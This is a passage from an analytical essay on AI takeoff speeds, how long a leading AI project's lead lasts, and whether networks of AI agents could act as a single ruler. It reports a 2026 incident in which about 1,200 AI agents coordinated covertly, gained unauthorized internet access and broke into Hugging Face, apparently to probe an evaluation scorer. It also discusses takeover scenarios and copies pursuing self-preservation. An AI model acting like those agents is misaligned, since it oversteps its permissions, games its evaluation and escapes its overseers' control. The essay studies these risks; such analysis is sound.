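The result is even more sensitive to how fast efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. Changing only that figure to tenfold raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the observed 9% would already be enough. With another estimate they list, 2.5 times a year, the threshold is about 18%.

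Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with his own model, in which an explosion requires two returns to be above 1. The first measures how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run on tasks it can already do, and the second how quickly it takes over new ones. He estimates the second at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He estimates the first at only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations using values drawn from these ranges.

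The 49% figure is not quite the chance of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli's model omits the computing power needed for experiments and training and assumes that the returns stay constant as AI improves. Anyone who expects computing shortages has reason to choose a lower number. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited range can't establish what happens beyond it.

The simulations are more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the speed of progress in efficiency. An explosion followed in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Estimates of the actual rate of progress differ by a factor of ten, and outsiders can't easily narrow them down because companies have published little since 2024 about how much computing power they used to train their models.

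## Would the first system to pull ahead stay ahead?

An intelligence explosion could put one project far ahead of everyone else, or it could advance a whole industry together. Which happens depends largely on how fast the followers learn what the leader knows, compared with how fast the leader improves. Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that followers usually learn fast enough to keep up, and that self-improving AI would probably be no exception.

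### Hanson's side of the 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange, which Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns tools that are each useful for improving the others. It sells almost nothing and uses every improved tool to make the next one, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that tools do sometimes improve one another in rapid bursts, but that these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in human history substantially changed the growth of the world economy.

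The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood how powerful computers could be earlier than almost anyone, and used its own tools to improve its tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

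Why would one small project improve so much faster than everyone else, when everyone else is also improving software and can buy or copy one another's results? A project that starts with a millionth of the world's resources would have to double them about twenty times, relative to the rest of the world, to catch up. To do that in two weeks, it would have to double them every 17 hours. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

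Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to improve the people designing them. He preferred to compare self-improving AI to the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing else on Earth was searching for better designs then, so the molecule had nothing to trade with, and everything now alive descends from it. But an AI project would have competitors searching too, many with similar methods. The comparison works only if the leader finds something that its competitors lack entirely.

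Hanson tried to test against history Yudkowsky's claim that progress speeds up when something changes the process that produces improvements, as sex did for evolution and science did for people. Hanson argued that farming and industry seem to have increased growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did, and that farming probably led to writing, not the other way round. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't talking about output. For example, a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may leave fewer wolves, because the supply of rabbits is fixed. The wolf example is fair, but his answer also means that economic history can hardly count for or against his theory.

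In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson based his own forecast on the three jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and he thinks all three came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. He called this evidence useful but weak. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* grants the trend in his data but asks what justifies extending it to AI. There are only three cases, and a company can keep a trained model on its own computers more easily than a farmer can hide a field of wheat.

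### What makes a lead grow or shrink

Hanson doubts the scenario in which a small team finds a single big innovation in software architecture (passage reproduced in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). According to AI Impacts, he doubts it because he thinks most innovation consists of many little things. He says that, judging by how often researchers cite each paper, no academic field progresses in large lumps.

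Hanson also wrote, in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), that three things are rare: advances that come in very large jumps, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. If each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all three would occur one time in a thousand. A reader objected that the first two go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also advance quickly. If the first guaranteed the second, the chance would be one in a hundred.

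The two men agreed more about which factors matter than their odds suggest. Hanson asked what determines the best firm's lead over the second best when several compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. The lead tends to be larger if past wins help a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, firms share technical standards, or they need parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He focused mostly on recursivity, while Hanson focused mostly on leaks and shared standards.

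Since then, the evidence on sharing has somewhat favoured Hanson. About fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checked its predictions and gave Hanson a slight edge. Yudkowsky had expected separate AI systems to find it hard to exchange what they had learned. The review points out that engineers routinely adapt one neural network to a new purpose, and can sometimes merge two by averaging the numbers inside them. Several readers thought this supported Yudkowsky instead, because averaging generally requires networks that began from the same partly trained model, and developers still train most new models from scratch.

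That dispute matters less for the size of a lead than it seems to, because a follower can benefit from the leader's work without splicing the leader's network into its own. It can learn the leader's methods from a paper or a new employee, or train its own model on text that the leader's model has produced.

More importantly, both men misjudged how successful AI would be built. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power would be needed. The large models that followed came from companies with huge amounts of computing power rather than from a small team in a basement. This weakens Hanson's argument in one respect, because a company that starts with a tenth of the world's AI resources has to double them, relative to everyone else's, only a little over three times to match the rest combined.

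### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler questioned whether any single system would take the lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources, and then stops. Some services develop new ones. The collection could eventually do anything a superintelligence could do, and it would improve itself by automating AI research. But no component would need long-term goals of its own, and people could combine the components as they liked. Drexler didn't rule out a superintelligent agent, but he argued that people could get the benefits without one and could use these services to help them deal with any that appeared.

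One objection to Drexler's proposal is that customers want agents. A manager gains more from handing over a month's work than from approving every step of it, so competition may reward systems that keep pursuing a goal unsupervised. Developers have also found it more efficient to train one broad model that can translate, write software and answer medical questions than to train thousands of narrow ones. They can still give the broad model bounded tasks, which preserves part of the proposal.

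But an AI system given a limited task can still act outside its limits. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents tasks of the kind Drexler described. The agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got access to the internet without authorization and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

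Drexler also says little about who would own the services. If one company ran the best service in every field, and also the service that develops new ones, it could pull away from its competitors without building a single agent. His proposal therefore reduces the chance that an AI takes control for itself more than the chance that people use AI to take control.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano accepted that AI would eventually improve itself very quickly, but he expected the world to have changed a great deal by then. In his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is slow compared with what he expected to follow but much faster than the roughly 3% of recent decades.

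His main argument is that a somewhat worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that can double the economy in a year, somebody will probably build one that can do it in four. Many people will pay for that earlier system, copy it and compete to improve it. The first superintelligence would then arrive in a world full of machines nearly as good, and its owner's rivals would have been using them for years.

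In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that investors would have the foresight to smoothly fund every useful step towards superintelligence, because financial markets had reacted late to the mortgage crisis and to Covid. An early version of a technology may also have no economic effect. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew, but nobody could have run an airline with it. If AI research has a similar threshold, the leader might cross it before the economy changes much.

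Christiano's argument is better supported for products than for private research. Companies have obvious reasons to sell a good coding assistant and to imitate a rival's. But a company could also use a better model internally for several months to improve its algorithms before selling anything, leaving the rest of the world no weaker version to learn from. Whether that delay matters depends on the speed of progress.

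### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the second four months behind the first. If capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that progress accelerates towards a vertical asymptote, and capability is 1 divided by the time left before it. When the leader has t months left, the follower has t + 4, so the ratio between them is

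(1/t) ÷ (1/(t + 4)) = 1 + 4/t

| Time the leader has left | Ratio if capability doubles every four months | Ratio if capability is 1 ÷ time left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 |
| 1 month | 2 | 5 |
| 1 week | 2 | about 18 |
| 1 day | 2 | about 120 |

A year before the asymptote, the accelerating case looks less worrying than the steady one, and nearly all of the separation between the leader and its rival comes at the end. Ord concludes that AI which improves AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Because of the limit on generation time, though, the final days shown in the table may never happen.

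The earlier growth model, in which efficiency starts out tripling every year, gives a more realistic sequence. At the start, a four-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower. By the time the leader's efficiency is doubling every 23 days, the ratio is about 16. If training time then kept the doubling time at 23 days, the ratio would rise to about 39 and stay there.

Efficiency is AI labour per computer, so a leader with less hardware than everyone else can still have more AI labour if it is efficient enough. Suppose the followers together have ten times the leader's computing power and are all four months behind. At the start, the leader has about a seventh as much AI labour as they do. Once it is 39 times as efficient as they are, it has almost four times as much. Hanson's claim that one project can't outgrow the world would be true at first and then false,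 even though nobody had stopped trading or copying.

The advantage wouldn't last by itself. The leader would slow down as it neared whatever ceiling the technology has, and the followers would reach the same level four months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to use those four months to prevent them from ever catching up.

### How long have leads lasted?

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year passed before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Later advances spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also let anyone download the model and published a description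 of its training.

Epoch AI, a research group, compared open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In 2024 it found that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two methods differ too much to show how quickly the gap closed, but neither result suggests that a company can keep an advance to itself for long.

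Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects this pattern to continue. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments from podcast interviews about AI. They summarize LeCun as arguing that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. They also found that people who disagree about existential risk from AI mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, and seldom about current facts. That fits this case, since someone can accept every lag above and still think such lags would be harmful in an intelligence explosion.

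Gaps between release dates may also understate the real lead if the leader holds its models back longer than its followers do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. If a follower had released an equally good model four months after GPT-4's release, having held it back for only one month, the public would have seen a four-month gap. But the follower would have finished its model ten months after OpenAI did.

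The incentive to delay releasing a new model would grow during an intelligence explosion, because the best use of the model might be to build the next one. Chan and colleagues note that companies use such systems internally first, and that they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. A leader that kept its model private would also stop giving competitors text to train on. It would lose revenue, however, and Hanson would rightly emphasize this because revenue pays for the computers. A company with enough savings could bear that loss more easily for a few months than for ten years.

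### Computers, theft and sabotage

Knowledge spreads more easily than hardware. If a leading developer had enough computers to run millions of automated researchers, a university that knew all its methods could still run only a small fraction of that number. The supply of chips is also concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. These bottlenecks help keep followers behind, but a supplier or its government could also cut off the leader.

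Theft could erase a lead in knowledge within hours. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes less than three hours. The thief would have the leader's current model but not its computers. In the growth model above, the speed of progress scales with computing power raised to the power of 0.6, so a thief with a tenth of the hardware would improve the stolen model at about a quarter of the leader's speed. The thief would start with an equally good model but then fall behind, unless it could also steal each new version.

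Rivals might also try to stop the leader. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. Large data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and are hard to hide, so a rival could find targets. Knowing when to strike would be much harder because the important progress happens inside a company's software, so a rival that expected to be overtaken within weeks might act on a rumour.

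Ben Zweibelson, who writes about military theory, describes a similar danger in *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), published in a journal of the Marine Corps University. He argues that an AI singleton could free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one. The two outcomes don't contradict each other because they belong to different stages. Before a singleton exists, the prospect of permanent rule by somebody else gives every state a reason to fight, but once one exists, nobody is able to. By Bostrom's definition, a side that still had to fight its rivals for supremacy wouldn't yet have a singleton, only a very strong candidate for one.

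Zweibelson thought in 2023 that such systems were decades or even centuries away, and he assumed that a singleton would be an intellect far beyond human understanding. His paradox doesn't depend on either assumption, because states can go to war over a machine that doesn't work if they believe it soon will.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly is the best historical test of whether a lead in a seemingly decisive weapon produces control. It lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it did not give the United States control. In June 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded the western part of Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb.

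Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In the middle of 1947 the United States had about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled. Being first gave it very little advantage until factories had built many bombs, and by then the lead was nearly over. An AI project could scale up faster, because it can copy a finished model onto every suitable computer it owns.

The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, almost four years later than the actual test. Spies had helped the Soviet project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet device was close to a copy of it. An AI company that believes it is a year ahead could be mistaken in the same way.

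A more basic limit on what the case can teach about AI is that an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb, so the American lead didn't compound. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955, again a few years later. A four-year lead in a field that moves at a steady pace is quite different from a four-month lead in one that is speeding up. The United States also couldn't have used the bomb to stop the Soviet programme without mass killing or the threat of it, whereas a state with a large enough lead in cyber attack might try to disable a rival's laboratories without killing anyone.

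The American monopoly is therefore good evidence that a lead alone doesn't bring control, and that whoever holds a lead may let it expire. But it doesn't show much about a lead that grows while its holder hesitates.

### Who would hold the lead?

A company with the lead would still have no army, and its government could inspect its offices, cut off its electricity or take over its computers. Before it could dominate the world, the company would have to win over, deceive or overpower that government. Secrecy would help, since officials can't restrain a capability they don't know about. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with privileged access to the best systems might use them to persuade key decision-makers one at a time.

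A state can add AI to the armed forces, courts and intelligence services it already has. Other states would be its main obstacle, but it could also endanger its own citizens. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems did that work, a coup would need the agreement of far fewer people. Chan and colleagues expect that automating important state functions will make it easier to seize or consolidate power. A small group whose lead in AI was much too small to take over the world might still take over one country, and could then use that country's resources to extend its lead.

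An AI has a lead of its own only if it can act against the wishes of the people who run it. Until then, the advantage belongs to its owners, however capable it is. This distinction matters most when somebody steals the model. Theft reduces the lead of the company or state that built it, but could help an AI with aims of its own, because a copy would then be running on a rival's computers, beyond the reach of the people who might have switched off the original. Two governments could each believe they had prevented the other from winning while copies of the same system worked for both. Any gain to that system would depend on whether its copies cooperated.

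## Could a network of many machines act as one ruler?

Anyone who predicts that a network of machines will rule the world is assuming that its members will work together and keep doing so. Copies of one AI system running in two rival countries might work together or against each other. Large groups often achieve things that none of their members could, without becoming anything that could rule. A stock market prices thousands of companies better than almost any trader can, but nobody can negotiate with it because it has no policy and no way to make binding commitments.

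### What would make a network one agent?

A network is more likely to act as one agent if its members want the same outcome, know the same facts and have a way to settle disagreements. Shared goals aren't enough. Two rescue teams looking for the same lost child can leave the far side of a hill unsearched if each assumes the other is covering it. A group can also act as one without shared goals. Ministers often want different budgets, but the state ends up with one because somebody has the authority to decide. A ruling network would need some equivalent of that authority.

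To pass Bostrom's stricter test, the network would have to be able to prevent every threat to its supremacy, including threats from its own members, and control the main features of its territory. Since he allowed a singleton to contain many independent agents with their own aims, quarrels inside the network don't disqualify it. But the network fails if nobody can stop a member from leaving with a large share of the computers. Bostrom also thought that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, so a good test of any network is whether it could end an arms race among its own members.

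The answer depends partly on how the network is organized. *Superintelligence* doesn't settle this, but engineers already build several kinds of network. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a central planner directs the other agents, systems in which agents interact as equals, and hybrids of the two. A network with a central planner passes Bostrom's test most easily, though in that case the planner is the ruler and the other machines carry out its decisions. In a network of equals, a common policy lasts only as long as the agents' interactions keep producing it.

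### Many copies of one mind

Bostrom defined "collective superintelligence" as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Of the three forms of superintelligence he described (speed, collective and quality), the collective form is the closest match for a company, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. But Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

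A group can meet this definition by performing well enough, even if its members don't act as one. If the world's scientists became a thousand times as productive, they might qualify as a collective superintelligence, although nobody directs them and many of them dislike each other. Adding members to a group can also increase its output without making them agree. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, treats collective intelligence as a way to think faster or better, not as a separate way of being more intelligent.

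A network of machines might act as one ruler if the machines ran copies of the same program. Human organizations work hard to get employees to serve the organization, because employees also have families, ambitions and other job offers. Bostrom thought a "copy clan", a group of identical programs with a common goal, could avoid these problems. Programs might also exchange memories directly.

But copies of a program are guaranteed to have a common goal only if that goal is about the world and not about whoever holds it. If a thousand copies all have the goal of making a certain company profitable, they agree about what should happen. If instead each has the goal of keeping itself running, and there is only enough computing power for nine hundred, they are rivals. The goal has the same wording in every copy, but "itself" refers to a different machine each time.

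Copies also diverge as they have different experiences. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) points out that an agent in a group may have to depart from its own goals for the group's sake. Someone monitoring only that agent can't distinguish this from a real change of goals, so the group needs its own check. For example, agents could debate or vote, and correct one another's mistakes.

Voting works badly among copies, though. If eleven independent agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) warns that linked language models may agree too early because they share biases from training. A message that an enemy uses to deceive one copy may also deceive all the others,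 which is a serious weakness in a ruler that has to withstand every threat.

Even copies with a common goal have to do different things to achieve it. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this with a guessing game. Each AI agent names a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 64 and ten identical agents all guess 6, the total is 60. If they all move to 7, it is 70. They can alternate between 6 and 7 forever unless they split up, with four guessing 7 and six guessing 6.

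Groups of GPT-4.1 agents could solve the game, but each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of fifteen had a little over a third of the odds of a group of three. In the main experiment, with groups of ten, Riedl gave some groups only the rules, gave others distinct personas, and gave a third set personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Only the third set developed stable, complementary roles in pursuit of the target. Members of a real network could usually talk and assign roles, so the game makes coordination look harder than it would be, but it still shows that copies of a good player don't automatically work well as a team.

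### Monopoly and the global brain

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives a different reason to expect one network. He imagines a superintelligent server with social relations to billions of people and applies Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its size. Two separate networks with four billion users each would together be worth half as much as one network with eight billion. Users would therefore keep moving to the larger network until it had a monopoly.

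This result depends almost entirely on squaring the number of users, which treats every possible connection as equally valuable, although most people have no wish to talk to most other people. Some critics of Metcalfe's law think value grows more like *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of users. With that formula, the two half-sized networks are together worth about 97% of the single large one, and a slightly better product could easily outweigh the difference.

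Networks can also connect without merging. People with accounts at different email companies can write to each other because the companies use a common standard, so they get most of the benefit of one network without one owner. A company might refuse to connect with its competitors, as social media companies often do, which would make Hibbard's monopoly more likely. But even a company that served everybody would monopolize only a market, and a government could still regulate it or break it up.

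Other writers expect the network itself to become something like a mind. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has argued that people, computers and the links between them are developing into a "global brain", a nervous system for the planet. In the 1990s he and Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn as a brain does, by strengthening the links people use often. Morris (2025), in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, cites Heylighen among others for the view that intelligence arises in nested, self-organizing networks and that no intelligence exists in isolation. She counts financial markets and ecosystems among these networks because they sense changes, adapt and reallocate resources.

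Heylighen's global brain differs from Vinge's waking networks mainly in that nothing has to wake up. It grows out of what people already do online, and Heylighen generally describes it as having no central controller, so it is a poor candidate for a ruler. Morris may be right that a market solves problems that none of its traders could solve. But when two traders want opposite things, the market has no aim of its own to decide between them. A global brain would become a singleton only if it acquired a common policy and the means to enforce it, and becoming more connected doesn't by itself supply either.

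### How large can one mind be?

The speed of light limits how closely a worldwide network can coordinate. The farthest point on the Earth's surface is about 20,000 kilometres away, and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least

20,000 ÷ 300,000 ≈ 0.067 seconds, or 67 milliseconds

People hardly notice a delay of 67 milliseconds. But for a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, as Vinge imagined for the prisoner in the locked house, it is equivalent to 67,000 seconds, or more than 18 hours, of human thought. A reply takes at least as long again. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so in practice each message would take more than a day of the machine's time.

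The same arithmetic suggests how large a very fast mind could be. Suppose that a human thought combines signals from across the brain in about a tenth of a second. A mind running a million times faster would have a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. To be as tightly connected as a human brain, it would have to fit inside a building. A planet full of such machines would be more like a society that communicates by post than a single mind. The limit loosens if the machines are slower. In the time a message takes to reach the far side of the world, a machine running at a thousand times human speed would do about a minute's worth of human thinking.

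Slow messages don't prevent rule, though. In the eighteenth century, a letter from London to India took about half a year, yet the East India Company governed large parts of India from London. It delegated to governors, who sometimes started wars that the directors didn't want. A network of copies might do better, because each copy could often work out what the others would decide without asking them. But this works only while the copies know the same facts, and a copy wouldn't yet have the latest news from the far side of the world.

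A rebellious copy could use the 18 hours to plan, but it would still have to act in the physical world. If it needed three days to build weapons, the rest of the network would find out well before it finished. If it only needed to copy itself onto other computers, it could finish before the network found out.

### Intelligence like a city

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026 by three researchers from Google and several universities, calls the idea of a single ascending mind "almost certainly wrong" (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organization. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A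 Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the whole economy, but the system he belonged to managed that economy.

They expect the next step to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, with intelligence growing "like a city". An agent facing a hard problem could split into several copies, give each a part of the work and recombine the results. A copy that got stuck could split again.

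This is a plausible account of how capability might grow, but it leaves open who would be in charge. The Sumerian scribe, for example, worked within a system ruled by a king. An agent that creates copies, assigns their tasks and absorbs their results heads a hierarchy, however many copies it makes. Evans and colleagues also compare AI with the major transitions in evolution, which include the step from single cells to animals. An animal's many specialized cells no longer compete as independent organisms, and the body usually destroys those that try. If AI followed that path, the result would be many AIs acting as one, which is close to Bostrom's singleton.

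### What debate inside a model shows

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on a study that two of them helped write. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, examined the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI then counted how often the reasoning resembled a conversation, for example when it contained questions and answers or opposing views.

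The reasoning models did this much more often, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for the problem and the length of the text. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained questions followed by answers about 34 percentage points more often than the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base, and shifts of perspective about 21 points more often. DeepSeek-R1 also had more of these exchanges on harder problems.

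To find out whether the conversation helps, the researchers altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and fell to 23.8% when they pushed the pattern the other way. Much of the effect may be specific to the pattern they chose, because accuracy was only about 4 points higher when they strengthened a random conversational pattern than when they strengthened a random non-conversational one.

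Researchers also trained a small model, rewarding it for correct answers and proper formatting but never for conversation. Its output still began to include self-questioning and comparisons of different approaches. Small models first trained on dialogues then learned faster than those first trained on monologues. For one model, the dialogue version reached 40% accuracy after 150 steps of the later training, compared with about 18% for the monologue version.

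This is good evidence that back-and-forth reasoning helps models solve some problems. Evans and colleagues make the stronger claim that conversation causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard tasks. But the direct interventions used small models, mostly on an arithmetic game, and the evidence about the large models is correlational.

The results are even weaker evidence about how many powers there will be in the world. All the voices in a model's reasoning come from the same network and produce one answer, much as a person who questions their own arithmetic is still one person. None of the voices can keep its own computers, reject the answer or leave. Kim and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion in a simulated group or one mind simulating a discussion.

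If anything, the study slightly helps the case for a single ruler. People often argue that a dictator makes bad decisions because nobody dares to disagree with him. A machine that can generate serious disagreement internally could get some of the benefits of an open society without sharing power. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2005 that a machine singleton might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

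Evans and colleagues' argument is stronger when they discuss what people should build. They want AI systems in different branches of government and in companies to check one another, as in the American separation of powers. A labour department's AI, for example, might audit a corporation's hiring algorithm. The proposal is sensible, but it implies that plurality needs protecting. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A court whose AI is two years behind the one it audits would probably catch few problems. Chan and colleagues add, however, that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve the balance.

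### The agents that organized themselves

The clearest evidence so far of many AI agents coordinating without permission is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

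So agents can form a large group around a common purpose even when their developers have tried to keep them apart. This is a reason to doubt that a collection of AI systems is safe just because the systems are separate. It also makes the earlier worry about copies on rival governments' computers less far-fetched.

But 700 agents with a common project fall far short of a ruler. The aim METR inferred was narrow and concerned a test that all the agents faced. Their shared situation gave them a reason to cooperate, so we can't tell from the incident whether the group would have held together if its members had wanted different things. We also can't treat the 500 who didn't join as dissenters, because METR says the 700 were the vast majority of those active in the group at the time.

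### Losing control without a ruler

People could also lose control without any machine, or group of machines, gaining it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice help, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for people.

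If AI does the work more cheaply, this dependence on people weakens. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits on influencing politics and culture. This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power.

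People might get richer for a while. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 70% to 10%. They can buy about 43% more, but they don't control the other 90% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

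Such a world would fail Bostrom's test for a singleton, because no agency in it, including the machines, could stop the process. A singleton might prevent gradual disempowerment, since Bostrom claimed that singletons could steer a population away from evolutionary paths with terrible outcomes. But a power strong enough to halt the competition might also be strong enough to rule permanently, which is a problem for anyone who fears both outcomes.

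Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people wouldn't give up their influence so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the driving force and society as passive. He says the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, and that they include little organized resistance. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

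Jedlička's point about differences between countries is a good one, though Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition puts any country that holds back at a disadvantage. The history of resistance is less encouraging, since Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts from them, and automation removes that kind of leverage. His criticism is therefore strongest for the early stages, while a strike can still stop production. If people wait until machines can do nearly everything, their strikes may no longer disrupt anything, even if they keep the right to strike.

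Jedlička also proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. They might riot, elect a government that bans AI, or go to war over it before any machine could rule. This could preserve human control, or destroy it, because frightened people sometimes give a government emergency powers, and a government with powerful AI might not give them back.

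## Does controlling people require a human-like mind?

A machine probably wouldn't need a human-like mind to control people, but it would need to know a lot about them. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "human-like", which can mean conscious experience, human motives, human ways of reasoning or an understanding of people. Every human ruler has had all four, so we can't learn from their example which ones a ruler needs.

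### Four meanings of "human-like"

Conscious experience is the felt side of a mind, such as what it is like to be in pain. If two machines behaved identically in every situation but only one of them felt anything, people would find both equally hard to resist. So a machine doesn't need conscious experience to control people unless some of the thinking required is impossible without it, as a few theories of consciousness come close to claiming.

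A ruler has to consistently favour some outcomes over others, or it wouldn't be steering events. But it might not have human motives such as ambition, fear, pride or affection, and it could favour outcomes that no person has ever cared about.

A machine can win some contests without reasoning like a human. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, it made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Some expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so this is only weak evidence that unfamiliar reasoning would work equally well in politics.

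Controlling people seems to require some understanding of them, though how much depends on the method. A machine that ruled by persuasion would have to know what people believe and want, while one that controlled the electricity supply might need to know little except that people depend on electricity. Neither machine would need a human-like mind. Beekeepers, for example, know that smoke calms bees, and they manage tens of thousands of them without sharing their senses or wishes.

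### What control does require

A machine that controlled people would need:

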